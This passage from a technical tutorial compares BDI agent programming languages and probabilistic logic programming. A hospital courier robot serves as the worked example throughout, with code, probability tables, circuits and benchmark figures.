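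The cause is that `at(ward)` looks like it describes a state but works like the name of a procedure. Khan illustrates the difference with a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. If someone moves the chair, the plan fails, although the cat could still reach the food another way. If someone clears the table, the plan succeeds but the cat stays hungry. And if there is food on the chair, a cat that has only the plan ignores it and jumps to the table. In 3APL, another early agent language, a programmer can add rules that abandon a plan once its purpose is fulfilled, but each possible remainder of the plan needs its own rule, so a three-step plan needs three rules.

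Hübner and colleagues showed that Jason programmers can get declarative goals without any change to the language. Their pattern turns the courier's crossing plan into three:

```
+!at(ward) : at(ward)                <- true.
+!at(ward) : at(pharmacy) & ~in_use  <- cross; ?at(ward).
+at(ward)  : true                    <- .dropGoal(at(ward),true).
```

The first plan does nothing if the robot is already on the ward. The second ends with a test, so it succeeds only if the robot believes it has arrived. The third abandons any remaining steps as soon as the robot finds that it is on the ward, however it got there. With this pattern, if the crossing is unsuccessful, the test fails, the failure plan waits ten seconds, and the robot tries again. The test checks the robot's belief, not its actual position, so a robot with a faulty position sensor can still unload in the wrong place.

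A maintenance goal describes a state to preserve, such as a battery at least 20% full. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan explain in *BDI Agent Architectures* that an agent with such a goal adopts a plan when the state no longer holds, or when a warning condition indicates that it soon won't. The ban on occupied corridors requires a check before the robot enters, because a plan that starts after the violation comes too late.

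In AgentSpeak, the usual way to program a reaction is a plan triggered by a change of belief, such as `+battery(B) : B < 20 <- !recharge.` Bordini and colleagues object that the resulting intention has no goal. Only the designer knows that the purpose is to keep the battery charged, so the agent can't tell when it has achieved that purpose or whether the purpose still matters. In their extension of Jason and ASTRA, a related language, every plan belongs to an explicit goal and can contain its own reactive rules. A rule about the corridor filling up could then go inside the delivery plan and apply only during a delivery. This adds work for the interpreter, which must check every active goal's success condition in each cycle.

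### Commitment: when to drop a goal

An agent's commitment strategy is the rule for when it drops a goal. It determines whether a stranded courier that will never deliver the medicine should keep trying. Khan describes three strategies that Rao and Michael Georgeff defined. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved the goal, so the stranded courier tries forever. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal, for example because a doctor has cancelled the prescription.

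Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque similarly tied goals to reasons. In their theory, an agent can hold a goal relative to some condition and drop it when the condition becomes false. This suits subgoals well, since the courier has no reason to cross the corridor once nobody wants the medicine.

In practice, designers often choose a commitment strategy without noticing. The failure plan above applies only at the pharmacy, so it doesn't cover a robot that is stuck in the corridor. What happens then depends on a configuration setting: Jason either posts the goal again or drops the whole intention. It is better to write the decision into the program:

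```
+stranded : true <- .dropGoal(at(ward),false).
-!on_ward(med) : stranded <- call_porter.
```

The value `false` means that the goal has become impossible, so the delivery plan that needed it also fails, and the robot calls a porter. The designer still has to supply a way to recognize `stranded`. CAN, a language from 2002, makes this harder to forget by including a failure condition in its goal construct. `Goal(success, plans, failure)` keeps trying the plans until either the success or the failure condition becomes true.

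### Declarative goals from the start: GOAL

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced a language in which every goal describes a state. A GOAL program has no plan library. Its decision rules select a single action from the agent's current beliefs and goals (the syntax varies between versions):

```
beliefs { at(pharmacy). }
goals   { on_ward(med). }
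program {
  if a-goal(on_ward(med)), bel(at(pharmacy), not(holding)) then load.
  if a-goal(on_ward(med)), bel(at(pharmacy), holding, free) then cross.
  if a-goal(on_ward(med)), bel(at(ward), holding) then unload.
}
```

The condition `a-goal` holds if the agent has the goal and doesn't yet believe that it has achieved it, and `bel` tests the agent's beliefs. If the robot tries to cross but perceives that it is still at the pharmacy, the `cross` rule applies again. If a porter has meanwhile delivered the medicine and the robot learns of it, no rule applies and the robot drops the goal. Neither case needs failure-handling code. The rules form a strategy, but several may apply at once, and the strategy doesn't specify which to choose.

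GOAL also requires a specification of each action, in the style of STRIPS:

```
unload { pre { at(ward), holding } post { not(holding), on_ward(med) } }
```

The agent uses the postcondition to update its beliefs, so a robot that fails to cross will believe it is on the ward until a sensor corrects it. GOAL, with Prolog for its beliefs, also makes the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the agent cannot prove as false. The safe rule for the corridor therefore relies on a positive report, `free`, and the program must delete that report when the sensor stops sending readings.

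According to the GOAL project's website, blind commitment is the default. A programmer can override it with rules that drop a goal, but Khan points out that GOAL cannot express that a goal has become permanently impossible. He also considers its decision-making primitive, because its rules depend only on the present state. For example, GOAL would not help a courier with a weak battery and two wards to serve work out that it should go to the nearer ward first. This simplicity allowed de Boer and colleagues to give GOAL a proof theory, which they used to prove an example program correct.

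### Programs with open choices: Golog

In Golog, the designer writes a program in which some decisions are left open, and the interpreter settles them by reasoning with an action theory. Here is the courier's program, using the fluents and axioms of the situation calculus theory:

```
load ; ( unload | return | (¬InUse? ; cross) )* ; (AtWard ∧ ¬Holding)?
```

A semicolon means "then", a vertical bar means "either of these", and an asterisk means "repeat any number of times, possibly none". A condition followed by a question mark is a test, which lets the program continue only if the condition holds. Golog also has procedures and an operator that picks an object, such as any one of several medicines. The statement "if φ then A else B" is short for `(φ?;A) | (¬φ?;B)`, and "while φ do A" is short for `(φ?;A)* ; ¬φ?`.

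`Do(δ,s,s')` means that program δ, starting in situation s, can legally end in situation s'. Its definition follows the structure of the program:

```
Do(a,s,s')      =  Poss(a,s) ∧ s' = do(a,s)
Do(φ?,s,s')     =  φ(s) ∧ s' = s
Do(δ1;δ2,s,s')  =  there is an s'' with Do(δ1,s,s'') ∧ Do(δ2,s'',s')
Do(δ1|δ2,s,s')  =  Do(δ1,s,s') ∨ Do(δ2,s,s')
```

To run the program, the interpreter tries to prove that some final situation exists. Suppose the robot starts at the pharmacy with an empty tray and a free corridor. Loading is possible and leads to `do(load,S0)`. Skipping the loop fails the final test, because the robot isn't on the ward. Inside the loop, unloading and returning are impossible at the pharmacy. The corridor is still free, since loading doesn't affect it, so the robot can cross. The final test now fails because the medicine is still on board. On the second pass unloading is possible,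 and the test succeeds with

```
s' = do(unload, do(cross, do(load,S0)))
```

This term is both the proof's answer and the robot's plan. The designer decides how much search to leave to the interpreter, from ordinary planning, where the program loops over all actions and ends in a goal test, to an ordinary program with no open choices. Putting the ban on occupied corridors in the program keeps a later safety proof from being circular.

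Golog finds the entire plan before the robot moves. ConGolog adds programs that run concurrently, which requires defining execution one step at a time because one program can act between two steps of another. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) defines ConGolog's two basic relations: `Trans(δ,s,δ',s')` holds if one step of δ in s can lead to s' with δ' still to execute, and `Final(δ,s)` holds if δ may stop in s. For example, the courier's first step turns "load, then the rest" in `S0` into "the rest" in `do(load,S0)`. ConGolog redefines `Do` to mean that a chain of `Trans` steps leads to a program and situation for which `Final` holds.

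The interpreter runs two programs side by side by taking the next step from either of them. ConGolog also has priorities and interrupts, so a designer can let a recharging routine take over whenever the battery is low. However, interleaving brings back a problem that Jason has. The test `¬InUse?` and the action `cross` are separate steps, so another program may act between them.

Sensing causes a different difficulty, because an interpreter that plans everything in advance must choose actions before the sensor readings are available. In Khan's example, a program does either a or b, senses whether q is true, and continues in one of two ways before a final test. The interpreter has to find a first action that works for both values of q, and loops may add many more cases. IndiGolog instead picks one possible action, executes it, takes in the sensor readings and repeats. This is quick but can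 lead into a dead end, so the designer can wrap part of a program in a search operator, written Σ, which allows a step only if the rest of that part can still finish. IndiGolog monitors plans from such a search and replans if the environment changes.

Its standard implementation assumes the agent will know enough to evaluate each test when it reaches that test, so the courier has to sense the corridor before the test `¬InUse?`. The implementation evaluates tests by regression, whereas FLUX, a related language, uses progression.

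### 2APL, DALI and LPS

2APL grew out of 3APL and combines declarative goals with plans. It handles false tests differently from Jason, which matters when moving a program between the two. According to de Silva and colleagues, a 2APL plan that reaches a false test such as `?at(ward)` waits until the test is true, whereas in Jason the test can trigger a plan for making it true, and fails if it doesn't. A 2APL courier that was back at the pharmacy would wait at that test indefinitely.

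DALI extends Prolog with events. A reactive rule such as `corridor_freeE :> crossA.` responds to an external event, marked by the suffix E, with an action, marked by the suffix A. DALI also has internal events, which are conclusions that the interpreter repeatedly tries to derive at a frequency the programmer sets. These let the agent act without first receiving a message or a sensor reading. DALI stores what happened as time-stamped past events, so a rule can check whether and when the robot closed a door.

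Robert Kowalski and Fariba Sadri's LPS (Logic Production Systems) combines reactive rules with a causal theory in the style of the event calculus. A causal law such as `cross initiates atWard` states an effect, and a reactive rule of the form "if this happens, then that must follow" gives the agent a goal to make true. The interpreter keeps only the current state and overwrites facts as they change.

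Bordini, Costantini and colleagues compare DALI, AgentSpeak and LPS in *From pure Prolog to logic Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*. They find that LPS lacks communication between agents and deadlines for reactive rules, and that it remains more theoretical than practical. Designers of DALI and Jason co-wrote the paper, so the comparison isn't neutral.

### What each language has built in

| Language | Goals | Effects of actions | Utilities | Probabilities | Verifier |
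|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak/Jason | Triggers for plans; declarative by pattern | None | Only in extensions | Only in extensions | External; translation to model checkers |
| GOAL | Declarative | Pre- and postconditions | None | None | Proof theory; separate language vGOAL |
| Golog, ConGolog, IndiGolog | Tests within the program | Full action theory | Only in DTGolog | Only in DTGolog | Separate tools and proofs |
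| 2APL | Declarative | Belief updates | None | None | None |
| DALI | Events that run once | Preconditions; memory of past actions | None | None | None, though its semantics supports checking |
| LPS | Conditions that rules require | Causal laws | None | None | None |

De Silva and colleagues point to the AgentSpeak extensions AgentSpeak(XL), which accepts utilities and deadlines for goals, and AgentSpeak(PL), which stores uncertain beliefs in a Bayesian network. DTGolog, a decision-theoretic variant of Golog, supports probabilities and rewards. Yang and Holvoet derived the specification language vGOAL from GOAL's reasoning mechanism to make the decisions of autonomous systems safer.

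For the courier as it stands, Jason is the easiest choice if the staff already have procedures for each situation and the robot mostly has to react. GOAL fits better if crossings often fail, because a GOAL agent reconsiders what to do after every action. IndiGolog is worth the extra work of writing an action theory if the order of deliveries matters and a wrong first move would have serious consequences. An agent written in any of the three needs an extension to weigh a late dose against a lost robot.

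### Why few developers use them

Doubts about BDI agents are almost as old as the languages. Rao and Georgeff (1995) reported that decision theorists thought three mental attitudes were too many, while sociologists thought they were too few. System builders saw little practical use in logics that lacked complete axioms and efficient procedures.

The adoption figures suggest that many builders stayed unconvinced. Logan collects three sets of them in *An Agent Programming Manifesto*. A 2008 survey of industrial agent projects received 25 responses, and at most 24% of the projects used a BDI language. Michael Winikoff analysed industry-track papers from the main agents conference in 2010 and 2012 and found that most of the systems didn't need goal-based agents. The largest survey, by Müller and Fischer in 2014, covered 152 applications, of which 46 were mature. About 10% of the mature ones clearly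 used a BDI platform, and all of those used JACK, a commercial product.

These numbers are old, and 25 responses is a small sample. The 2014 survey also invited contributions on multi-agent topics, which probably lowered the share of projects about single intelligent agents, and the platform was unknown for some applications. Bordini, Costantini and colleagues maintain that AgentSpeak and DALI have proved successful in industrial applications. But they also cite a review of 395 articles published since 2005, in which Java was the most widely used language for agents and Python was the most popular in recent years. Jason and JACK both run on Java, so the review doesn't show how many of the articles used a BDI language, but none of this evidence points to wide adoption.

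Logan blames the languages, arguing that nearly all of them select a predefined plan by event and belief and offer some support for handling failure. A competent programmer can do the same in an ordinary language. The languages leave the hard decisions to the programmer: which of several applicable plans to adopt, which intention to advance, and what to do when intentions conflict. Jason has a function for each choice of event, plan and intention, but changing one requires writing it in Java. Most BDI languages cannot represent costs, preferences, time or resources.

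If a second request arrives while the courier robot is still loading the first medicine, the robot doesn't yet believe that its tray is full, so the delivery plan is applicable again and the robot adopts it as a new intention. It then tries to load the second medicine onto a full tray. Bratman's intentions were supposed to rule out this conflict. Khan found in 2007 that no agent language ensured that an agent's plans were consistent with its declarative goals.

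Others in the field drew different conclusions from the same figures. Winikoff recommended that researchers stop designing agent languages and work on the interaction between agents instead. Logan replied that this advice could be self-fulfilling, since developers may be building systems of simple agents because the languages don't help them build intelligent ones. Koen Hindriks, one of GOAL's designers, asked for better tools, easier use and closer integration with other AI techniques.

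The reliance on hand-written plans has also been questioned. Plan libraries made sense in the 1980s because planners were slow. Logan notes that by 2012 the best planners solved more than half of a competition's problems in under 100 milliseconds each, which is fast enough for many robots. Some BDI languages had already added planning by then. CAN-PLAN, for example, can search its plan library for a complete course of action before it acts, although the search ignores the agent's other intentions. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) derives plans from a logic about what agents can bring about. Learning can also help agents choose between plans, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites work on agents that learn the context conditions of their plans.

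### Joining BDI agents to language models

A large language model can draft a plan for a situation that the designer never considered. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that the model suggest beliefs and plans, while a BDI architecture uses explicit rules to decide whether to adopt them, monitors their execution and revises them. For the courier, an adoption filter might reject any drafted plan that crosses the corridor without a fresh sensor reading.

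Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea (2026), in *astra-langchain4j*, built a simpler connection. Their library lets an ASTRA plan insert the agent's current beliefs into a prompt, send it to a language model, and extract values from the reply. In one test the model chose the moves in tic-tac-toe. It consistently lost to a program that always took the first free square, and it sometimes picked a square that was already taken. Asking the model to review its own moves didn't help, since it occasionally rejected every move. A version that first asked whether the position was a losing one beat the simple program for a while, then lost to it on a later day. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer ones have long overtaken, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The illegal moves are the more useful result for a designer, because a single context condition,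 "the square is free", would catch them all.

Other systems put the language model inside the cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which adds language models to Jason agents, and NatBDI, in which beliefs and plan contexts are sentences in ordinary English. To decide whether a plan is applicable, NatBDI uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Hospital staff could then read and change the courier's plans without learning a programming language. But the courier would depend on the model's prediction of whether "the corridor is clear" follows from "nobody has reported anyone in the corridor", whereas Jason's two negations give a definite answer.

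## Adding probabilities and computing with them

As they stand, Jason, GOAL and IndiGolog cannot compute the probability that the medicine reaches the ward. Probabilistic logic programming makes this possible by attaching probabilities to some of the facts in a logic program and leaving the rules unchanged. ProbLog does this for Prolog with very little new notation.

Suppose the hospital gives the robot a second route, by a service lift. The robot can deliver if its battery is charged and at least one route is open:

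```
0.9::charged.
0.7::corridor_free.
0.6::lift_works.

can_deliver :- charged, corridor_free.
can_deliver :- charged, lift_works.

query(can_deliver).
```

The top three lines are probabilistic facts, each true with the stated probability. The last line asks for the probability of `can_deliver`.

### The distribution semantics

Most languages of this kind share a definition that Taisuke Sato published in 1995, the distribution semantics. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, set it out for ProbLog. Each probabilistic fact is an independent choice between including the fact and leaving it out. A total choice C settles all of them at once. If the facts are f1, ..., fn with probabilities p1, ..., pn, then

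```
P(C) = (product of pi for every fi in C) × (product of 1 − pi for every fi not in C)
```

Each total choice, together with the rules, makes an ordinary logic program. Whatever that program derives is true, everything else is false, and the result is called a world. The probability of a query q is the total probability of the worlds in which q is true:

```
P(q) = sum of P(C) over every C that, with the rules, derives q
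```

Three facts give 2³ = 8 worlds:

| `charged` | `corridor_free` | `lift_works` | Probability | `can_deliver` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.028 | no |
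| no | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012 | no |

The robot can deliver in the top three, so the answer is 0.378 + 0.252 + 0.162 = 0.792.

Adding the probabilities of the proofs gives the wrong answer when more than one proof can hold at once. Here there are two proofs, one for each rule. The corridor proof has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the lift proof has 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. They add up to 1.17, which is impossible for a probability. With smaller probabilities, the wrong total could be below 1 and the error might go unnoticed. Both proofs hold in the top row of the table, where both routes are open, so the sum counts that row's 0.378 twice. Subtracting it once gives 0.792, as before. With m proofs, the corrected sum can have 2^m − 1 terms, one for every non-empty combination of proofs.

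The product formula requires the facts to be independent. A power cut would stop both the lift and the charger, so the designer should add the power cut as its own probabilistic fact and make the lift and charger facts depend on it. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy medical program in which assuming independence puts the probability of heart disease at 0.07%, when the correct value lies between 1.5% and 2.1%.

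### Outcomes that exclude one another

The three outcomes of a crossing are certainly not independent, since exactly one of them happens. Written as separate facts, `0.8::arrived` and `0.05::stranded` would leave a 4% chance that the robot has arrived and is also stranded. ProbLog's annotated disjunctions prevent this:

```
0.8::result(T,arrived); 0.15::result(T,back); 0.05::result(T,stranded) :- attempt(T).

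attempt(1).
attempt(2) :- result(1,back).
delivered :- result(T,arrived).
```

For each attempt T, at most one of the three results is true. According to ProbLog's documentation, if their probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability of an implicit extra option in which none of them is true.

Annotated disjunctions are a convenience, because independent facts can express the same distribution. One fact, true with probability 0.8, determines whether the robot arrives. If it does not arrive, a second fact, true with probability 0.75, determines whether the outcome is "back" (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15) or "stranded" (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05).

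The query `delivered` also has two proofs, but they cannot both hold because the robot makes a second attempt only if the first one left it back at the pharmacy. Adding their probabilities is therefore correct here: 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.92. A hospital that wants the medicine to arrive with probability at least 0.9 has to allow a second attempt.

The corridor never changed in the successor state axioms, but annotated disjunctions can also make its state vary over time. The documentation includes a weather model in which each day's sun or rain depends on the day before, and the same rules work for a corridor. Suppose a free corridor stays free with probability 0.8, an occupied one empties with probability 0.4, and both states are equally likely at the start. The probability that the corridor is free is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 after one step and 0.64 after two.

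### How ProbLog computes the answer

Thirty probabilistic facts give more than a billion worlds, so ProbLog cannot simply list every world. ProbLog2, built by Fierens and colleagues, turns the program into a Boolean formula and the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

It starts by finding the relevant ground program. It works backwards from the query, as Prolog does, and keeps only the rules and facts it meets, with constants in place of variables. This step would drop facts about a second robot, along with any rule whose body contradicts the user's reported observations. In tests on social networks and web pages, removing the contradicted rules shrank the ground program by only 17% on average, but the resulting formula had up to 90% fewer clauses, because removing a few rules can break a cycle.

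The next step is the formula. A rule gives a sufficient condition for its head, and under the closed-world assumption the head is true only if some rule derives it. The two courier rules therefore become one equivalence:

```
can_deliver ↔ (charged ∧ corridor_free) ∨ (charged ∧ lift_works)
```

This translation is incorrect when rules form a cycle. Fierens and colleagues give the example of two friends who each smoke if they are stressed or if the other's smoking influences them. The equivalences allow a world in which neither is stressed and each smokes because the other does. When neither is stressed, the logic program does not derive that either smokes, because no proof of it starts from the facts.

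ProbLog2 can handle such cycles in two ways. One collects all the proofs and removes the circular ones, so that the second friend's smoking can depend on the first friend's stress but no longer on the first friend's smoking. The other rewrites the rules with auxiliary statements. Removing proofs gives smaller formulas on small problems but takes far too long on large ones, where rewriting is still fast. The same kind of cycle appears in a courier's rules for working out which rooms it can reach through doors that open both ways.

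ProbLog2 then gives each probabilistic fact two weights, its probability p for "true" and 1 − p for "false". Derived statements such as `can_deliver` have weight 1 either way. The weight of a truth assignment is the product of the weights of the values it assigns, and weighted model counting adds up the weights of all assignments that make the formula true. If the formula also requires `can_deliver` to be true, the assignments that satisfy it are the top three rows of the table, and their weights add up to 0.792.

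To avoid going through the assignments one at a time, ProbLog2 compiles the formula into a circuit called a d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. This is a circuit for the courier's query, with the value of each node and without the derived statement:

```
AND = 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792
├── charged: 0.9
└── OR = 0.7 + 0.18 = 0.88
    ├── AND = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
    │   ├── corridor_free: 0.7
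    │   └── OR = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1
    │       ├── lift_works: 0.6
    │       └── ¬lift_works: 0.4
    └── AND = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
        ├── ¬corridor_free: 0.3
        └── lift_works: 0.6
```

Evaluation runs from the leaves to the top, multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR. Multiplying is correct because the branches of an AND share no facts (decomposability), and adding is correct because the branches of an OR can never both be true (determinism). The circuit avoids the double counting by splitting on whether the corridor is free, so its lower branch counts the lift only when the corridor is not free. The OR with value 1 ensures that both branches above it contain the same facts, a third condition called smoothness.

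The first version of ProbLog used binary decision diagrams, which are d-DNNFs restricted to testing one fact at a time, in the same order along every path. This restriction makes larger problems harder to compile. On a task of classifying linked web pages, Fierens and colleagues could compile decision diagrams for at most 4 pages and d-DNNFs for up to 18.

ProbLog2 can reuse a compiled circuit, which suits a robot whose rules stay the same all day while its sensor readings vary. Counting on a d-DNNF takes time proportional to its size, and *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) states that the circuit remains a d-DNNF when some facts are fixed as true or false. If the lift's reliability falls to 0.5, only the numbers change, and the answer becomes 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.765.

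### Where exact computation breaks down

Weighted model counting is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists, and no known algorithm solves the hardest of them quickly in every case. Compilation moves the hard computation to an earlier stage but does not remove it.

In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the formula's treewidth, which measures how far its connections are from forming a tree. Even long chains have low treewidth. In a hidden Markov model, where an unseen state changes step by step, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so modeling a whole day of people entering and leaving one corridor takes little computation.

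Grids are much harder. Fierens and colleagues tested both versions of ProbLog on computing the probability that a path exists to the far corner of a 16 × 16 grid, where each connection exists with probability 0.5. From six diagonal steps away, the first ProbLog took 1.2 seconds on average. From seven, it never finished within the 300-second limit. ProbLog2 took 110 seconds from ten steps away and never finished from twelve. A hospital floor with many alternative routes, any of which may be blocked, poses the same type of problem.

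Sometimes the formula itself is too big to compile. *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026) describes a family of short programs for which Dice, another probabilistic language, must create 2^n new variables before it can start counting. Short programs can even have probabilities as small as 2^(−2^n), which take exponentially many digits to write.

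Sampling gives approximate answers. In its simplest form, the computer draws every probabilistic fact at random, runs the resulting logic program, and records how often the query succeeds. After 10,000 draws, the typical error on the courier's 0.792 is about 0.004, which is good enough for most purposes. But a collision with a probability of one in a million would probably never occur in 10,000 draws, so the estimate would be zero. Observations also make simple sampling difficult, because most random draws may contradict them. ProbLog2 can instead use MC-SAT, which calls a logic solver at every step to find another world that fits the observations.

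Lifted inference gives exact answers by treating interchangeable objects as a group, but it limits what the designer can write. If each of 100 identical robots has an independent 5% chance of being stranded, the chance that at least one is stranded is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, which can be computed without considering all 2^100 worlds. Facts about particular robots break up the group and reduce the advantage. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) applies the idea to compilation, for sentences with at most two variables. Its compiler branches on types of object, whereas ordinary compilers branch on single facts. On problems with up to 20 objects, it produced smaller circuits than three ordinary compilers, and in less time. Some rules need more than two variables, such as "if a door joins X to Y and another joins Y to Z, then Z is two doors from X", which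 needs three.

### Conditioning on evidence

Suppose the robot reports that it cannot deliver. The designer adds the line `evidence(\+ can_deliver).`, and ProbLog computes conditional probabilities with the usual formula:

```
P(q | evidence) = P(q and evidence) / P(evidence)
```

Five of the eight worlds fit the report, with a total probability of 0.208. The battery is flat in four of them, whose probabilities add up to 0.1, so the probability of a flat battery rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.208, or about 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.66 for a corridor that is not free and 0.71 for a broken lift. Two passes through the circuit, one up and one down, are enough to compute all three probabilities. This calculation is the probabilistic version of diagnosis, and it gives the staff more information than a list of possible faults would.

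Evidence represents what someone has found out. A causal query such as "would a new battery have helped?" is about the effect of changing something, so it needs a different calculation.

### Learning the probabilities

If the hospital has complete records, learning is just counting. A battery that was charged on 90 of 100 mornings gets the probability 0.9. With incomplete records, ProbLog2 uses expectation maximization, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

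1. Use the current probabilities to estimate whatever each record leaves out.
2. Count as before, with these estimates as fractional cases, to get new probabilities.

With the courier's current probabilities, a record containing only "could not deliver" counts as 0.48 of a flat battery, and ten such records count as 4.8. Each round makes the records at least as probable as before, although the process can settle on a solution that is not the best. Each record's circuit needs compiling only once, because later rounds change only the weights. Fierens and colleagues generated data from a program with known probabilities and recovered those probabilities well, even when each example included only 10% of the facts.

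For safety work, the weakness of estimating probabilities by counting is that it gives zero for events that have not happened yet. A robot with a 5% risk of being stranded on each crossing has about an 8% chance of completing 50 crossings without being stranded. Counting would put its risk at zero, making stranding impossible in every later calculation. The usual protection is a prior, which amounts to adding some imaginary cases to the data. Priors can make a large difference. On real web pages, Fierens and colleagues' method did better than Alchemy, a rival learning system, on three of four test sets, but a version of Alchemy with a strong prior won on all four.

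### When a program has several answer sets

ProbLog accepts a program only if every total choice leads to exactly one world. That excludes programs like the one about Dilbert, which had two stable models. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) gives a similar example, in which Anna and Kilian are drinking tea when the doorbell rings, and each will answer it if the other does not. The rules allow two outcomes but do not assign them probabilities. Other languages that add probabilities to answer set programming differ in how they treat such cases.

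The credal semantics adds no odds of its own and returns an interval. With hospital names, an example from Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, looks like this:

```
0.2::urgent.
0.3::routine.
robot :- urgent.
robot; porter :- routine.
```

The robot takes urgent requests, and either the robot or a porter takes routine ones. The semicolon in the last rule separates alternatives that have no probabilities attached, unlike those in an annotated disjunction.

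| Requests | Probability | Answer sets | Does the robot go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | one | no |
| routine only | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | two | in one of the two |
| urgent only | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | one | yes |
| both | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | one | yes |

The lower probability is the total probability of the worlds where the robot goes in every answer set, which is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. The upper probability also includes the world where it goes in only one of the two answer sets, which adds 0.24 and gives 0.44. Any division of the 0.24 between the two answer sets gives a value in this range. Rückschloß and Weitkämper would give each of their tea drinkers a probability of one half, and the same even split here would give a probability of 0.32 that the robot goes.

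An interval is the right result when something outside the specification makes the choice, such as a dispatcher whose habits nobody has measured. A cautious designer uses the lower number for a good event, such as a delivery, and the upper number for a bad one, such as a collision. Azzolini and colleagues also allow preferences between answer sets. If the hospital prefers to send the robot, the routine-only world has a single best answer set, and the probability is exactly 0.44. It is safer to check that every world has at least one answer set, because the total omits the probability of any world without one.

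This generality makes the computation harder. Deciding whether the upper probability exceeds a threshold is complete for the class PP^NP, so the counting would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. Azzolini and colleagues compared aspmc, a solver that compiles circuits, with one that enumerates the total choices one by one. On a set of small scheduling problems with two people, aspmc took 223 seconds in total and enumeration took 5. With nine people, aspmc took 279 seconds and enumeration took more than three and a half hours. On a marketing problem, enumeration could handle at most four people, while aspmc handled ten in 338 seconds.

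LPMLN attaches weights to rules, and a world may break a weighted rule at a price. Suppose a camera reports that the corridor is free, a less reliable door sensor reports that it is in use, and the designer gives the reports weights of 2 and 1:

```
2 : free.
1 : in_use.
:- free, in_use.
```

The last rule has no weight, so no world may break it. To test a candidate world, LPMLN drops the rules that the candidate breaks and checks whether the candidate is a stable model of the rest. The candidate's weight is e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. That gives e² ≈ 7.39 for "free", e ≈ 2.72 for "in use", and 1 for neither. Dividing by the total, 11.11, turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In ProbLog, two facts that must not both be true would need a similar correction by hand.

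LPMLN is a good choice when rules or reports contradict each other and the designer knows roughly how much to trust each. Its weights are hard to interpret, as Rückschloß and Weitkämper remark about weighted formulas in general. For example, without the door sensor's report, the same weight of 2 would make "free" 88% probable.

In P-log, the designer declares which attributes are random and can state probabilities for some of their values. P-log divides the remaining probability equally among the other values. If the staff had measured only the 0.8 probability of a successful crossing, P-log would assign 0.1 to each of the other two outcomes, which is twice the real risk of being stranded. P-log also has separate commands for observing a fact and for making it true. It fits best when an answer set program already describes the domain, the random events are clear, and the agent has to distinguish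 what it saw from what it did.

*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* shows how to translate P-log programs into LPMLN. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) points to plingo, which adds several probabilistic modes to the answer set solver clingo. ProbLog is simpler and sufficient for a courier whose faults are independent and have measured frequencies.

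### Neural predicates

A robot often gets its facts from a camera, and the probabilities then come from a neural network. DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, lets a program call the network directly. In the notation that Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, use for a burglar alarm, the courier's camera would become:

```
nn(corridor_net, Image) :: corridor_free(Image).
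```

For each image, the network `corridor_net` outputs the probability that the corridor is free, and the program uses it like any other probability. Since the circuit contains only additions and multiplications, it is easy to compute how the answer changes with each input. In the courier's circuit, raising the probability of `corridor_free` by 0.01 raises the answer by 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.01 = 0.0036. Training uses these rates to pass the error in the final answer back to the network, so the network can learn to recognize a free corridor from records of whether the robot could deliver, with no labels on the images.

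The standard test is addition. The system sees images of two handwritten numbers with N digits each, and during training it learns only their sum. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, compared several systems on accuracy and on reasoning time per example:

| System | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91%, 0.48 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
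| Scallop (exact) | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Scallop (best k proofs) | 83%, 0.02 s | 75%, 0.95 s | timeout | timeout |
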